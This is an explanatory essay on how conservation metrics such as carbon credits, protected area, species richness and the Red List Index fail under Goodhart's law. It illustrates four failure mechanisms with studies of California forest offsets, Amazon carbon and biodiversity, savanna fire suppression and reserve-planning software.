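# How conservation metrics fail under optimization, and which failures AI systems would inherit

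## What conservation metrics stand for and the four ways they fail

Conservation metrics are numbers that governments, companies and charities use to judge the state of nature, such as tonnes of carbon held in a forest, hectares under legal protection, counts of species and indices of extinction risk. Each stands in for something harder to measure. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that such a number tends to become a less reliable measure of what it stands for once people use it as a target. The same problem arises with computer programs that plan reserves or manage land, because they need a number to maximise.

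Botanists wanted to measure how threatened the world's plants are, but with almost 380,000 known species, they could not assess them all. In *Green Plants in the Red*, Brummitt, Bachman and colleagues (2015) drew a random sample of 1,500 species from each of four large groups and added every known conifer, cycad and other gymnosperm. They sorted as many as they could into the categories of the IUCN Red List, the extinction-risk register of the International Union for Conservation of Nature. The Sampled Red List Index for plants is based on close to 4,000 of these species. The index is 1 if every species is in the safest category, Least Concern, and 0 if all are extinct. Plants scored 0.86, about level with mammals. The researchers planned to reassess the same species every five years to track changes in the index.

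The botanists then raised a possible problem with their own index. If conservation effort went only to the sampled plants, the index would rise and readers would infer that plants in general were safer, even though the other 99 percent were no better off.

Each species scores between 0 (Least Concern) and 5 (Extinct), and the index is 1 minus the total score divided by the highest possible total. With close to 4,000 species, roughly 200 improvements of one category each would lift the index from 0.86 to 0.87. That is a meaningful rise because these indices move slowly. *Measuring trends in extinction risk* (Butchart, Akçakaya and colleagues, 2025), a review of the Red List Index's first two decades, reports that the index for birds fell by only 0.49% between 1988 and 2008. Concentrated effort can have a larger effect on a small group of species. The Durrell Wildlife Conservation Trust worked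 on 17 vertebrate species, and an index calculated for those species alone rose by 67% between 1988 and 2012, although raising an index was not the aim. Even so, 200 improvements would require a great deal of conservation, since all the work done for birds worldwide over two decades prevented the equivalent of 39 one-category drops.

Brummitt and colleagues thought the risk was real but modest, because the sample is large and broad and a combined index would eventually cover tens of thousands of animal and plant species. Their best argument is that 59% of the threatened species were listed under a criterion for small range, which usually also requires continuing decline in the range or its habitat. Getting such a plant off the list therefore tends to mean halting the damage to a place, which also benefits its unsampled neighbours. This seems right when conservation work protects habitat,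 but the argument is weaker when somebody fences off and tends one stand of one species. Nobody can check yet, because the sampled plants have been assessed only once and the reassessment is still under way.

### Goals, proxies and credits

A goal is whatever the manager wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. In the plant case, the goal is fewer extinctions among all plants. The index is a proxy, a measured quantity that the manager uses in place of the goal. "Metric" means the same thing here, but also suggests that the number is in use. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls a number a measure until somebody makes decisions with it, and a metric from then on.

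In crediting schemes, the counterfactual is what would have happened without the project. Nobody can observe it, so every figure for it is an estimate. Considering it can completely change how we judge a project. Butchart and colleagues report an estimate that the index for Durrell's 17 species would have fallen by 23% if the work had stopped in 1988. The worldwide indices keep falling, but the status of land vertebrates would have worsened at least a fifth faster without conservation.

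A baseline is the figure a crediting scheme adopts for what would have happened without a project, and the scheme measures the project against it. Ecologists also use the word for a first reading, such as the plants' 0.86. A credit is a certificate for one unit of benefit beyond what would have happened anyway. For carbon, the unit is one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas. Biodiversity has no agreed unit. In *What is a unit of nature?*, Wauchope, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2024) found that almost all the new biodiversity credits they reviewed use the hectare as their unit, but each scheme has its own way of scoring what a hectare contains.

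Suppose a forest project's baseline predicts that 100 hectares will be cleared over ten years, but only 40 are. The scheme credits the project with saving 60 hectares. At 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare, the project receives 24,000 credits, one per tonne. If 50 hectares would have been cleared without the project, it saved only 10 hectares, or 4,000 tonnes, and five-sixths of its credits represent no avoided emissions. This kind of over-crediting is the main criticism of REDD+, the family of schemes that issue credits for reducing deforestation and forest degradation.

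### Why managers use proxies anyway

Conservation managers need metrics because biodiversity includes genes, populations, species and whole ecosystems, and a minister or fund manager who has to compare options this year can't measure all of it. *The why, what, and how of global biodiversity indicators* (Jones et al., 2011) lists the most important uses of these metrics as raising awareness, auditing what managers do, and informing the choice of policy. These uses create very different incentives to tamper with the numbers. Hardly anyone has a reason to distort a bird count for a newspaper graph, but managers do have a reason to distort a count used to audit them.

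Metrics are often chosen for convenience. Purvis (2025), in *Bending the curve of biodiversity loss requires a ‘satnav’ for nature*, observes that the availability of data collected for other purposes has strongly shaped biodiversity indicators. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, argues more generally that what is easy to measure is rarely what is important. Protected area, for example, is cheap to measure, objective and comparable between countries. Barnes, Glew and colleagues, in *Prevent perverse outcomes from global protected area policy*, grant that it has motivated governments, but they compare using it to judging a health service by its number of beds, without checking whether it has trained staff or whether the patients live.

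| Metric | What it stands for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tonnes of carbon credited | Less carbon dioxide in the air because of a project | Error in the baseline; clearing that moves next door; later fires and felling; wildlife |
| Protected area | Nature kept safe from damage | Staff, money and enforcement; whether the land was under threat; which species live there |
| Species richness (number of species present) | The variety of life at a site | Which species they are; how common each is; what they do in the ecosystem |
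| Red List Index | Average extinction risk across a set of species | Species outside the set; changes too small to shift a category; genetic diversity; the state of ecosystems |

These omissions can change which policy looks best. Nicholson, Collen and colleagues (2012), in *Making Robust Policy Decisions Using Global Biodiversity Indicators*, modelled 53 species of large African mammals under several policies. Expanding protected areas to 17% of every country did almost nothing for the animals if management stayed as poor as before. Managing the existing areas well did far more, but a government that judged the policies by hectares protected would have chosen the expansion.

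The Red List Index ranked the policies correctly in the same model, but under the policies without better management it fell steeply and later began to rise, even though the mammals were no better off. This happened partly because the Red List rules assess decline over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer, so the early losses eventually dropped out of the calculation. It also happened because populations that had nearly vanished no longer had much effect on their species' overall trend. Nobody in the model was trying to raise the index, so a proxy can mislead even without an optimizer, meaning any person, institution or program that searches for actions with a high score. Goodhart's law describes what happens when a proxy does have an optimizer.

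### Goodhart's sentence

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, Goodhart said, "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." Most people know a later version by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* quotes both. Strathern's wording is easier to remember, but Goodhart's is more exact about what breaks. The regularity is the observed link between the number and something else, which was the only reason to watch the number. That link can collapse even if the number is perfectly accurate.

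Conservation has the problems described by both Goodhart's law and the related Campbell's law. The social scientist Donald Campbell was concerned that people learn to exploit the indicators used to measure them, which corrupts the activity those indicators were meant to monitor. According to Manheim, Goodhart, an economist, was concerned that an inference drawn under one set of rules fails under another.

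Adrian Newton applied the law to conservation in *Implications of Goodhart's Law for monitoring global biodiversity loss* (2011), which Brummitt and colleagues cite when they ask what would stop people from working only on the sampled plants. The stakes have risen since then, because governments now use such metrics to report on their own performance. The Kunming–Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, which more than 190 countries agreed to in 2022, has a small set of headline indicators for tracking progress. Purvis lists the Red List Index as one of them, used to track the goal of cutting extinction risk by 90% by 2050. Coverage of protected and other conserved areas is the headline indicator for the target of conserving 30% of land and sea.

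### Four mechanisms

Goodhart's sentence does not specify how the collapse happens. Manheim and Garrabrant, who were thinking more of public policy and artificial intelligence than of ecology, distinguish four mechanisms.

Regressional failure comes from measurement error. Suppose a county surveys 200 ponds for newts, one night each, and buys the ten with the highest counts. Those ponds probably hold more newts than most, but luck also raised their counts, perhaps through a warm night or a sharp-eyed surveyor. Next year's counts will on average be lower, even if nothing has happened to the ponds. Choosing the highest scores also selects for errors that inflated them, so the true values tend to be lower than the scores suggest. Because no proxy is exact, every proxy has this problem to some degree.

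In an extremal failure, optimization moves the system to conditions where the observed link between proxy and goal no longer holds. Suppose ecologists find more kinds of wild bee in meadows with more flowers per square metre. A charity then searches satellite images of a whole country for the most densely flowering fields, expecting them to have the most kinds of bee. The top of its list is oilseed rape, thousands of hectares of a single crop. The link held in meadows, but selecting for the highest flower density led the charity to cropland, where it does not hold.

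Causal failure occurs only when someone intervenes and changes the proxy by some means other than advancing the goal. Suppose owls nest in hollow old trees, and a forester who wants more old woodland counts owl nests to track it. If the forester hangs up nest boxes and the count doubles, the wood still has no more old trees than before.

Adversarial failure occurs when a second party with different aims manipulates the proxy because someone uses it to make decisions. If a government paid farmers for each field where an inspector found a rare orchid, some farmers would set out pot-grown orchids the week before the visit.

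The potted orchids and the nest boxes both raise a count without changing the habitat, but the people using them have different motives. The forester may be misled by the count but deceives no one else, while the farmer wants the government's money. Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme allows for this overlap, since the second party can cause any of the other three failures, and the exact boundaries between the failures are open to dispute.

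### Selecting and intervening

A manager can use a metric to select or to intervene, and the four categories rest on this distinction. Selecting means choosing among things that already exist, such as ponds or woods. Manheim and Garrabrant model this as a regulator who accepts every state of the world that scores above some threshold and rejects the rest. A manager who intervenes changes something and so creates a state that was not among the original options.

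A charity that can afford one wood could reasonably choose the one with the most owl nests, because where nobody has interfered, nests depend on hollow trees and a high count is good evidence of old woodland. The charity might suffer a regressional failure if the count was high by chance, or an extremal failure if the highest count in the country came from a row of abandoned barns. It will not suffer a causal failure, because it has done nothing to the nests. Once the forester puts up boxes, owls can nest without hollow trees, so the same count is no longer good evidence of old woodland.

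Regressional failure shrinks as measurement improves, so the county could reduce it by surveying each pond on five nights instead of one. Counting owl nests more carefully will not repair the link that the boxes broke, because that failure is causal. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that causal failure can occur even when the manager understands the system correctly. In their example, a windmill builder has a good model of local wind speeds but puts up so many windmills that the wind changes.

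Most conservation work combines selection and intervention. An agency that creates a reserve first selects a site by ranking the candidates, then intervenes by changing what people may do there. A project can go wrong at either stage or both.

Brummitt and colleagues do not say which mechanism their worry about plants falls under, but the definitions make it fairly clear. Taking the average of a random sample is harmless. An intervention that improved the sampled species without affecting the others would be a causal failure. It would also be an adversarial failure if the officials behind it wanted a better figure to report and cared little about the rest of the flora.

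Manheim and Garrabrant say that the mechanisms often occur together. If the orchid scheme paid only for the hundred fields with the highest counts, some would be there because the inspector happened to count high and others because of the pots. The government could not tell the two groups apart from the counts alone, yet the lucky fields would need a second inspection and the others an unannounced one.

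A project can do some good even when its metric is broken. A Goodhart effect breaks the link between proxy and goal, but Manheim and Garrabrant note that, in one kind of causal failure, the outcome need not be worse than if nobody had optimized. Owls may benefit from nest boxes. The forest project with 24,000 credits did save 10 hectares, so a donor would have bought a real benefit, though a smaller one than advertised. Much depends on how people then use the number. If a company bought all 24,000 credits and emitted 24,000 extra tonnes of carbon dioxide because of them, the atmosphere would contain 20,000 tonnes more than if neither the project nor the purchase had happened.

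## Selecting on noisy measurements: regressional failures

How far the county's ten chosen ponds fall short of their newt counts depends on how much the ponds really differ and how noisy the counts are. Manheim and Garrabrant model this as M = G + error, where M is the metric, G is the goal and the error is drawn at random from a normal distribution (a bell curve). Suppose that the errors average zero and are unrelated to G, and that G is also normally distributed across sites.

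A manager who sees only M wants the best guess at G. Measure both from their averages, and try a guess of the form k × M. The guess misses by G − kM. If these misses still rose or fell with M, a different k would do better, so the best k is the one that makes their covariance with M zero. That covariance is the variance of G minus k times the variance of M, because the error is unrelated to G. It vanishes when k equals the variance of G divided by the variance of M. With normal distributions, zero covariance also means that M has nothing more to tell us about the miss, so no cleverer formula can beat this one:

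expected G = average + (variance of G ÷ variance of M) × (M − average)

The variance of M is the variance of G plus the variance of the error, so the fraction is below 1 whenever there is any error.

Suppose the true quality of sites and the error each have a standard deviation of 10 points. Each variance is then 100, the variance of M is 200, and the fraction is one half. M has a standard deviation of about 14. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring site of 100 scores about 35 points above average, of which only about 18 reflect true quality.

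| Sites compared | Standard deviation of error | Score of the top-scoring site | Its true quality | True quality of the best site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 35 | 18 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 54 | 27 | 39 |
| 100 | 5 | 28 | 22 | 25 |

*All values are average points above the mean site.*

Comparing 10,000 sites instead of 100 gets the manager a site about 9 points better, but the score rises by 19 points and the shortfall grows from 18 points to 27. This pattern depends on the errors being normally distributed. If they are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are far more common, searching more sites can stop helping altogether.

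Noise leads the manager to choose a worse site, as well as to expect too much of it. The best of the 100 sites is 25 points above average, but the manager gets one that is 18 above. The other 10 of the 35 points the manager expected did not exist at any site. If the manager surveys every site four times and averages the results, the standard deviation of the error halves. The chosen site is then better even though its score is lower, so a manager whose boss looks only at the score would do better to survey once.

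### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts met the same effect in business, where they estimate the value of each option and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, considered three options that are all worth zero, with unbiased estimates that each have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the client expects a gain of 0.85 on average and gets nothing. This disappointment comes entirely from picking the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler suspect that this experience is one reason decision makers become sceptical of analysts. They propose adjusting the estimates by Bayesian methods, which in the simple case means pulling each one back towards the average, as the formula above does.

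The expected disappointment from the optimizer's curse shrinks as the options' true values move apart. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced incorrect numbers in the original paper's simulation of this effect, but the pattern remained. If one option is far better than the rest, it will be chosen almost regardless of the errors, so its selection is little evidence that its estimate was too high. A manager should therefore trust the winning estimate least when the shortlisted forests are nearly identical.

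In the three-option example, the client's choice loses nothing, because no other option was better. But the client has a problem if it has already spent the 0.85 or sold it to somebody else.

### Errors in species maps

Software for choosing nature reserves considers far more options than any county surveyor could. With 1,600 patches of land to buy or leave, the number of possible reserve networks has 482 digits. The software typically works from a map of where each species lives, and these maps often include places where the species is absent. *Planning for robust reserve networks using uncertainty analysis* (2006) notes that the input data almost always contain errors and that typical selection methods ignore them.

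Langford, Gordon and Bastin (2009), in *When do conservation planning methods deliver?*, measured the effects of these errors. They needed to know where the species really were, so they built an artificial landscape of 1,600 patches and 200 species. They based the species' rarity and the number of species per patch on a survey of 4,080 kinds of plant in Victoria, Australia. Then they made a faulty copy of each species' map by adding patches at random until it had 30% too many. They gave the planning methods only the faulty maps. Patches had random prices, and the task was to buy at least one patch for every species as cheaply as possible.

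They compared four methods. Zonation, a widely used program, starts with the whole landscape and repeatedly removes the land whose loss would harm the species least. A simpler rule, "unprotected richness", always buys the patch with the most species not yet covered. "Simple richness" buys patches in order of their total number of species, and the last method buys patches at random.

| Method | Budget that seemed enough | Budget really needed | Ratio |
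|---|---|---|---|
| Zonation | 2.7% | 7.7% | 2.85 |
| Unprotected richness | 4.3% | 31.4% | 7.3 |
| Simple richness | 32.8% | 34.1% | 1.04 |
| Random | about 67% | about 77% | 1.15 |

*Budgets are shares of the cost of buying the whole landscape.*

The random method shows roughly how much error the faulty maps cause without optimization. All the errors were false presences, so even random selection was too optimistic, by about 15%. The two methods that looked cheapest were wrong by far more. The unprotected-richness rule gives high priority to a patch that appears to hold three uncovered species. If one of the three is a mapping error, that species is still counted as covered once the patch is selected, and the rule ignores it when choosing later patches.

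Langford and colleagues don't use Manheim and Garrabrant's categories, but choosing patches for the species on a faulty map looks like a regressional failure, though not a pure one, since the errors don't average zero. A plan that takes 2.7% of the landscape also has little redundancy, whereas one that takes two-thirds covers most species many times over, so a single false record rarely matters. Some of the gap between the methods must come from this difference in redundancy and some from selecting patches with false records, and the experiment can't separate the two.

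Zonation was still the best method on the true maps, which fits the formula because harder search helped, though much less than it seemed to. The choice of method mattered more than it appeared to on the faulty maps, where Zonation and the unprotected-richness rule were 1.6 percentage points apart. The real difference was almost 24 points. When the researchers spread the species more evenly across the patches, the rule needed 15 times the budget that had seemed enough, and did worse than buying at random.

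They also tested Marxan, another common program, which searches for cheap reserve networks that meet a target for each species. With a budget of 3% of the landscape's cost and maps that overstated habitat by 50%, Marxan appeared to cover all of the 50 rarest species but actually covered 56% of them. Better maps made a large difference only when the budget was 10% and the overstatement had fallen to about 10%. In this landscape, a government that paid to cut the overstatement from 50% to 20% would have gained little.

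Covering a species with reserves is a proxy for keeping it alive, so another of their experiments used population models of real species near Melbourne. The goal was to keep each species' expected lowest population above a fifth of its level without habitat loss, assuming all land outside the reserves was eventually developed. With accurate maps, the ringtail possum needed a reserve target of 100 hectares and the striped legless lizard 300. With maps that overstated habitat by half, the possum needed 600, and the lizard fell short even at 600.

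These are simulations with invented errors, and Langford and colleagues warn against applying the ratios to other landscapes. Still, a manager with real maps is in a worse position than the researchers, who knew the errors. *Raising the bar for systematic conservation planning* points out that nobody can work out a plan's true performance when the maps contain unknown errors. Planners usually vary the inputs a little and check whether the plan changes, which catches fragile plans but misses those that are stable and wrong.

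### Carbon-rich forests and California's averages

California lets polluters cover a small part of their emissions with offset credits, most of which come from forests across the United States. Forest owners earned most of these credits upfront, for the carbon their forest held at the start above a 100-year baseline. The baseline could not fall below a regional average for broadly similar forests. Badgley, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program*, found that 89% of projects had baselines within 5% of that average, so in practice the upfront credits measured a site's carbon minus the regional average. The error in this measure was the gap between the regional average and what that type of forest normally holds. In the Southern Cascades, the program averaged wet forests near the coast with drier ones inland. A typical mixed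 conifer forest in the wet part held about 150 tonnes of carbon dioxide per acre, while the regional average was 122. Its owner could earn up to about 28 credits per acre, before deductions, without changing anything.

Badgley and colleagues recalculated the credits of 65 projects by comparing each forest with government survey plots that had a similar mix of trees. They estimate that 30.0 million of the 102.1 million upfront credits (29.4%) were excess, with a 90% confidence interval of 20.5 to 38.6 million. One project, in a forest of mostly tanoak and Douglas fir, got half its credits because it was compared with an average that included sparse ponderosa pine. A few projects received too few credits, but projects clustered where the errors led to extra credits. The estimate assumes, in the owners' favour, that they would otherwise have logged down to whatever average the rules allowed.

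The state agency in charge rejected the study. California Air Resources Board's *California's Compliance Offset Program* (2021) objects that the new averages rest on small samples of unknown uncertainty, and that the study ignored the legal and financial limits on logging that owners must include in their baselines. On the first objection, the study's confidence interval accounts for sampling error in the plots, but not for mistakes in sorting projects into forest types. The second is weakened because those limits hardly ever kept baselines well above the regional average. As Pacific Forest Trust's *"Massive Over-Crediting" of California's forest offsets?* (2021) argues, the regional average does stop developers from claiming credit for not cutting their forests below the level of their neighbours'.

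Later evidence supports the critics. Song, Aldy and colleagues (2025), in *Selection and Over-Crediting in Forest-Based Carbon Offset Projects*, used field measurements from 62 projects in 20 northern states, including 34 projects in California's market. The forests in California's market were already gaining carbon relative to similar land before they joined, and Song and colleagues conclude that these projects brought no additional climate benefit. Strict baselines would remove the excess credits, but their model predicts that so many owners would leave the offset markets that total emissions would fall by less.

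Landowners know more about their own forests than the regulator does, and those whose forests the average makes look better than they are have the most reason to join. Economists call this adverse selection. It makes the California case partly adversarial as well as regressional, because the error came from the regulator's averages but the landowners chose whether to join. Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme allows this overlap.

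This can happen without anyone cheating. *Systematic over-crediting of forest offsets* (2021), the researchers' summary of their study, says the results don't depend on whether owners meant to exploit the rules. Some developers clearly did aim for the average, since the paperwork for one project describes using linear optimization, a standard mathematical technique, to bring its baseline as close to the average as possible.

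Even if owners had joined by lottery, there would probably still have been some over-crediting, because a forest above the average earned upfront credits while a forest below it owed nothing. Owners' knowledge of how their land compared with the average adds to that, but Badgley and colleagues do not estimate how much of the 30 million it explains. That share matters for the remedy. Averages that take more account of geography and tree species, which EDF's *New Research Shows Opportunity to Improve California Forest Carbon Market* recommends, would shrink the error for everyone. But owners would still know things about their land that the averages leave out, and those who stood to gain would still be the most likely to sign up.

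## Pushing a metric beyond the range where it was tested: extremal failures

A buyer who could measure every forest's carbon without error might still choose badly for wildlife. If ecologists have linked carbon to species only in forests with modest amounts of carbon, the link may not hold in the carbon-rich forests that the buyer picks, which would be an extremal failure.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms of this failure. In model insufficiency, the same relationship holds everywhere, but the ecologists have fitted too simple a version of it. For example, a straight line can closely match a gentle curve over a short range but miss it by a wide margin further out. In a change of regime, the relationship itself changes beyond some point, so even a perfect description of the surveyed forests would be wrong past that point.

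Suppose the surveyed forests hold between 20 and 80 tonnes of carbon per hectare, and the ecologists fit the line species = 28 + 0.6 × carbon. In one imaginary country, the true relationship is the curve species = 20 + carbon − 0.004 × carbon². In another, the line is exactly right up to 100 tonnes, after which the number of species stays at 88.

| Carbon (tonnes per hectare) | Species the line predicts | Species in the curved country | Species in the threshold country |
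|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 38 | 40 |
| 80 | 76 | 74 | 76 |
| 120 | 100 | 82 | 88 |
| 200 | 148 | 60 | 88 |

Within the surveyed range, the line is never wrong by more than two species in either country. At 200 tonnes, it is wrong by 88 in the first and 60 in the second. The buyer in the curved country chooses worse forests, because those with 200 tonnes have fewer species than those with 120. The buyer in the threshold country does no harm, but carbon above 100 tonnes brings no further benefit to wildlife.

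Ecologists in the curved country could discover the problem within the surveyed range, because the line is slightly too high at both ends and too low in the middle. In the threshold country, they would have to count species in the carbon-rich forests, since surveys below 100 tonnes would not reveal the problem. Land-use planning programs face a similar problem when they take a value per hectare estimated from small changes and apply it to the conversion of a whole region.

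### Carbon in the Amazon

Ferreira, Lennox and colleagues (2018), in *Carbon-focused conservation may fail to protect the most biodiverse tropical forests*, did count species in carbon-rich forests. They surveyed 234 sites of 0.3 hectares each in the eastern Amazon and recorded 1,537 plant species, 469 bird species and 156 dung beetle species. Thirty sites showed no sign of disturbance, 70 showed signs of logging, and 75 showed signs of both logging and fire. The other 59 were secondary forest growing back on abandoned farmland.

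They fitted lines that could bend in up to three places or not at all, so the method did not assume a threshold. Biodiversity rose strongly with carbon up to about 100 tonnes of carbon per hectare (about 367 tonnes of carbon dioxide). Above that, they found no statistical association.

| Type of forest | Variation in biodiversity that carbon explains, average of all groups | Variation in the number of large-stemmed plant species that carbon explains |
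|---|---|---|
| Secondary | 57% | 85% |
| Logged and burnt | 35% | 65% |
| Logged | 6% | 35% |
| Undisturbed | No association | 2% (not significant) |

Damage probably explains this pattern. Logging and fire remove both carbon and species, so among damaged forests the remaining carbon is a good measure of how damaged each one is. Undamaged forests differ in carbon for other reasons, perhaps their soil or a few giant trees, which may have little to do with how many species live there. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the general case, in which one cause drives both the metric and the goal, so the two are uncorrelated wherever that cause is constant. They say that selecting cases where it is constant resembles an extremal failure.

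Ferreira and colleagues also simulated a conservation programme that protected the sites with the most carbon, and compared it with one that protected the set of sites that together held the most species. The carbon programme could cover many fewer plant species in undisturbed forest, though the gap was smaller in secondary forest. The lack of a link between carbon and species explains only part of the gap. Carbon adds up from site to site, but species lists overlap, so even a programme that chose the sites with the longest lists would usually protect fewer species than the best set. Planning for carbon and species together recovered many of the missing species with a small loss of carbon.

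The simulated programme only chose among existing forests, so its failure cannot be causal. The failure would be a change of regime for a manager who learned the link in degraded forests and then used it to choose among intact ones. The change is fairly mild because the link flattens but doesn't reverse. Carbon still separates intact forest from young regrowth, so a buyer who followed it across the whole landscape would at least choose the richer kinds of forest.

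A project that added carbon by planting trees could have a causal failure rather than an extremal one. Nature-based Solutions Initiative's *Diverse tropical forests sequester more carbon than monocultures* describes a 16-year experiment in Panama in which plots with more tree species stored more carbon above ground. If carbon and diversity are linked partly because diversity adds carbon, adding carbon by other means need not add diversity. A plantation of one fast-growing species could store a lot of carbon and shelter very little wildlife, even at carbon levels that are ordinary for a forest.

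### Does the link really disappear?

Researchers disagree about whether carbon is any guide to tree diversity in intact forest. A team led by Martin Sullivan found no clear connection between a tropical forest's carbon and its number of tree species, according to RAINFOR's *Climate policies alone will not save Earth's most diverse tropical forests*. The main evidence on the other side came later, from Steur, ter Steege and colleagues (2022), in *Relationships between species richness and ecosystem services in Amazonian forests*. They compared 283 one-hectare plots across the Amazon and the neighbouring Guiana Shield. They too found no relationship when they pooled all the plots, but once they allowed for differences between six regions, forests with more tree and palm species held more carbon.

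This resembles Simpson's paradox, in which pooling groups removes or reverses a trend found within each one. If one region's forests store a lot of carbon but have few species, and another's store little carbon but have many species, the difference between regions can cancel the trend within each.

Ferreira and colleagues had only 30 undisturbed sites, and smaller plots, so they could have missed a weak link. But they also counted birds and beetles, which Steur and colleagues did not. The link that Steur and colleagues found is weak, since the number of species accounted for 3.4% of the variation in carbon and region for 54.9%. Within one region, a buyer would face a regressional problem, because carbon would be a very noisy proxy that still rose with the number of species. If the buyer searched the whole Amazon for carbon, they would mostly be choosing a region. Widening the search can therefore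 break the link even if no single forest is unusual for its region.

Liu, Scherer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Spatial Relationship Between Carbon Storage and Biodiversity*, gathered 1,081 correlations from 30 papers. The average correlation was moderately positive (0.30), but correlations were weaker and sometimes negative for threatened species and for species found nowhere else. In tropical and subtropical forests, the correlation was 0.29 higher in human-dominated landscapes than in natural ones. We would expect this from the Amazon threshold, since human-dominated landscapes contain more damaged forest. However, 81% of the correlations come from a single study, and Liu and colleagues suggest that poor data from remote forests may explain part of the difference.

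The figure of 100 tonnes probably doesn't apply everywhere. *Carbon-biodiversity relationships in a highly diverse subtropical forest* reports that aboveground carbon was largely unrelated to diversity across the food web, although total carbon, including carbon below ground, did predict it. These were secondary forests, the type in which carbon was the best guide to diversity in the Amazon. In the temperate rainforest of Alaska's Tongass, *Understory plant biodiversity is inversely related to carbon storage* (Carter and Buma, 2024) even found fewer understory plant species where the trees held more carbon. Shade is a likely reason, and *Structural characteristics mediate forest mitigation potential against climate change and biodiversity loss* uses it to explain a similar decline in temperate forests where beech dominates the carbon-rich stands.

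### Trees in savanna

Shade matters even more in savanna, where trees spread if people suppress fires. Abreu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2017), in *The biodiversity cost of carbon sequestration in tropical savanna*, studied 30 plots in a reserve in Brazil's Cerrado savanna after three decades of fire suppression. They estimated that the land had gained 1.2 tonnes of carbon per hectare per year since 1986. Plots that had turned into forest lost 27% of their plant species and 35% of their ant species. Among savanna specialists, the losses were 67% for plants and 86% for ants. The losses were most acute where the combined cross-section of the tree trunks reached about 15 square metres per hectare, roughly the point where savanna becomes forest and its grasses disappear.

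Even the plots that had become forest held only about 84 tonnes of carbon per hectare, topsoil included. In the Amazon study, carbon and species were still rising together at that level. So the amount of carbon was extreme for a savanna but not for a tropical forest, and a manager who expected more species to come with it would have been applying a relationship found in a different ecosystem. The charity that mistook oilseed rape for a rich meadow made the same kind of error.

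The failure under fire suppression seems to be both causal and extremal. Suppressing fire adds carbon by adding trees, and the trees shade out the savanna plants, so the intervention itself causes harm. But a buyer who merely picked the most carbon-rich of the 30 plots would also have ended up with few savanna species. The harm also depends on how far fire is reduced. Abreu and colleagues accept that in savannas that burn too often, modestly reducing fire benefits both carbon and wildlife. The worst damage seems to come when the savanna is pushed into becoming forest.

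Other grasslands show the same loss, though with less sign of a threshold. Wieczorkowski and Lehmann (2022), in *Encroachment diminishes herbaceous plant diversity in grassy ecosystems worldwide*, combined 42 field studies of places where trees or shrubs had spread. The number of herbaceous species (grasses, wildflowers and other non-woody plants) fell in 87% of cases. On average, there were 22% fewer species where woody cover had risen by less than 33 percentage points, 43% fewer where it had risen by 33 to 66, and 62% fewer above that. These steps are nearly even, so a manager shouldn't assume that the early stages are safe, although such broad bands could easily hide sharp thresholds at individual sites.

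The carbon gain may also be smaller than it looks. A burning experiment running in South Africa's Kruger National Park since 1954 includes plots without any fire. *Limited increases in savanna carbon stocks over decades of fire suppression*, by Zhou, Singh and colleagues, found that these plots held 23 tonnes more carbon per hectare than plots burned every three years, a gain of about 0.35 tonnes a year. The researchers call rates of 1.2 to 1.8 tonnes a clear overestimate, and blame methods that neglect carbon below ground and the time savanna takes to become forest. The Cerrado estimate is at the bottom of that range and counted soil carbon only to a depth of 20 centimetres. The Kruger result may not apply to the Cerrado reserve, though, which gets over 1,100 millimetres of rain a year while the Kruger plots get about 700. Zhou and colleagues agree that wetter savannas need more study.

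Zhou and colleagues found that suppressing fire in Kruger increased tree cover by 79% but total carbon by only 35%, because savanna already stores so much carbon in roots and soil. This makes tree cover an unreliable proxy for carbon there. One global estimate of how much carbon new trees could store assumed a gain of 283 tonnes per hectare in tropical grasslands and savannas, 12 times what Zhou and colleagues measured. They object to applying tropical forest carbon densities to grassy land. This looks like model insufficiency, since a model that mostly tracks trees misses the root and soil carbon that matters most where trees are few.

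### Counting species

In the Cerrado, the total number of plant species fell by 27%. The number of savanna specialists fell much more, but forest species moved in and offset part of the loss. Counting only some plants can even reverse the result. Abreu and colleagues note that earlier studies, which counted only trees, found a net gain in plant species as forest spread.

Fletcher, Green and colleagues argue in *Beyond Species Richness for Biological Conservation* that species richness is rarely a suitable main measure for conservation. Yet it is one of the most common metrics in rules that require developers to compensate for damage to nature. A species count doesn't reflect which species are present or how common each is. It also responds to gains sooner than to losses, because a single individual of a new species raises the count, but the count falls only when a species has lost every individual.

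Suppose a heath has 30 plant species and its owner cuts tracks across it. Ten common roadside plants arrive, and one seedling of each is enough to raise the species count to 40. Five heathland specialists decline from thousands of plants to a handful, but the count doesn't change. If all five die out a few years later, the count falls to 35, which is above the original 30, so the owner can still report an improvement.

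The species count can also fall when a project is succeeding. Fletcher and colleagues reanalysed 33 years of bird surveys on abandoned farmland in north-east England, where the aim was to restore woodland. The numbers of woodland bird species and individuals rose, but the total number of bird species fell because farmland birds left. A manager with a target for species richness would have had a reason to keep the land as fields.

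In Ghana, high-yield farming on less land would be better for bird populations than low-yield farming, even though the number of bird species in 25 one-kilometre squares fell steeply as farms produced more food per hectare. Low-yield farms need more land to grow the same amount of food. If the whole region farmed that way, almost half of the bird species would have populations less than half as large as they would be without farming. With high-yield farming and the rest of the land left as natural vegetation, no species would decline that much. Many birds can live on a low-yield farm in small numbers, so they still count towards its species total, but they need forest to be abundant.

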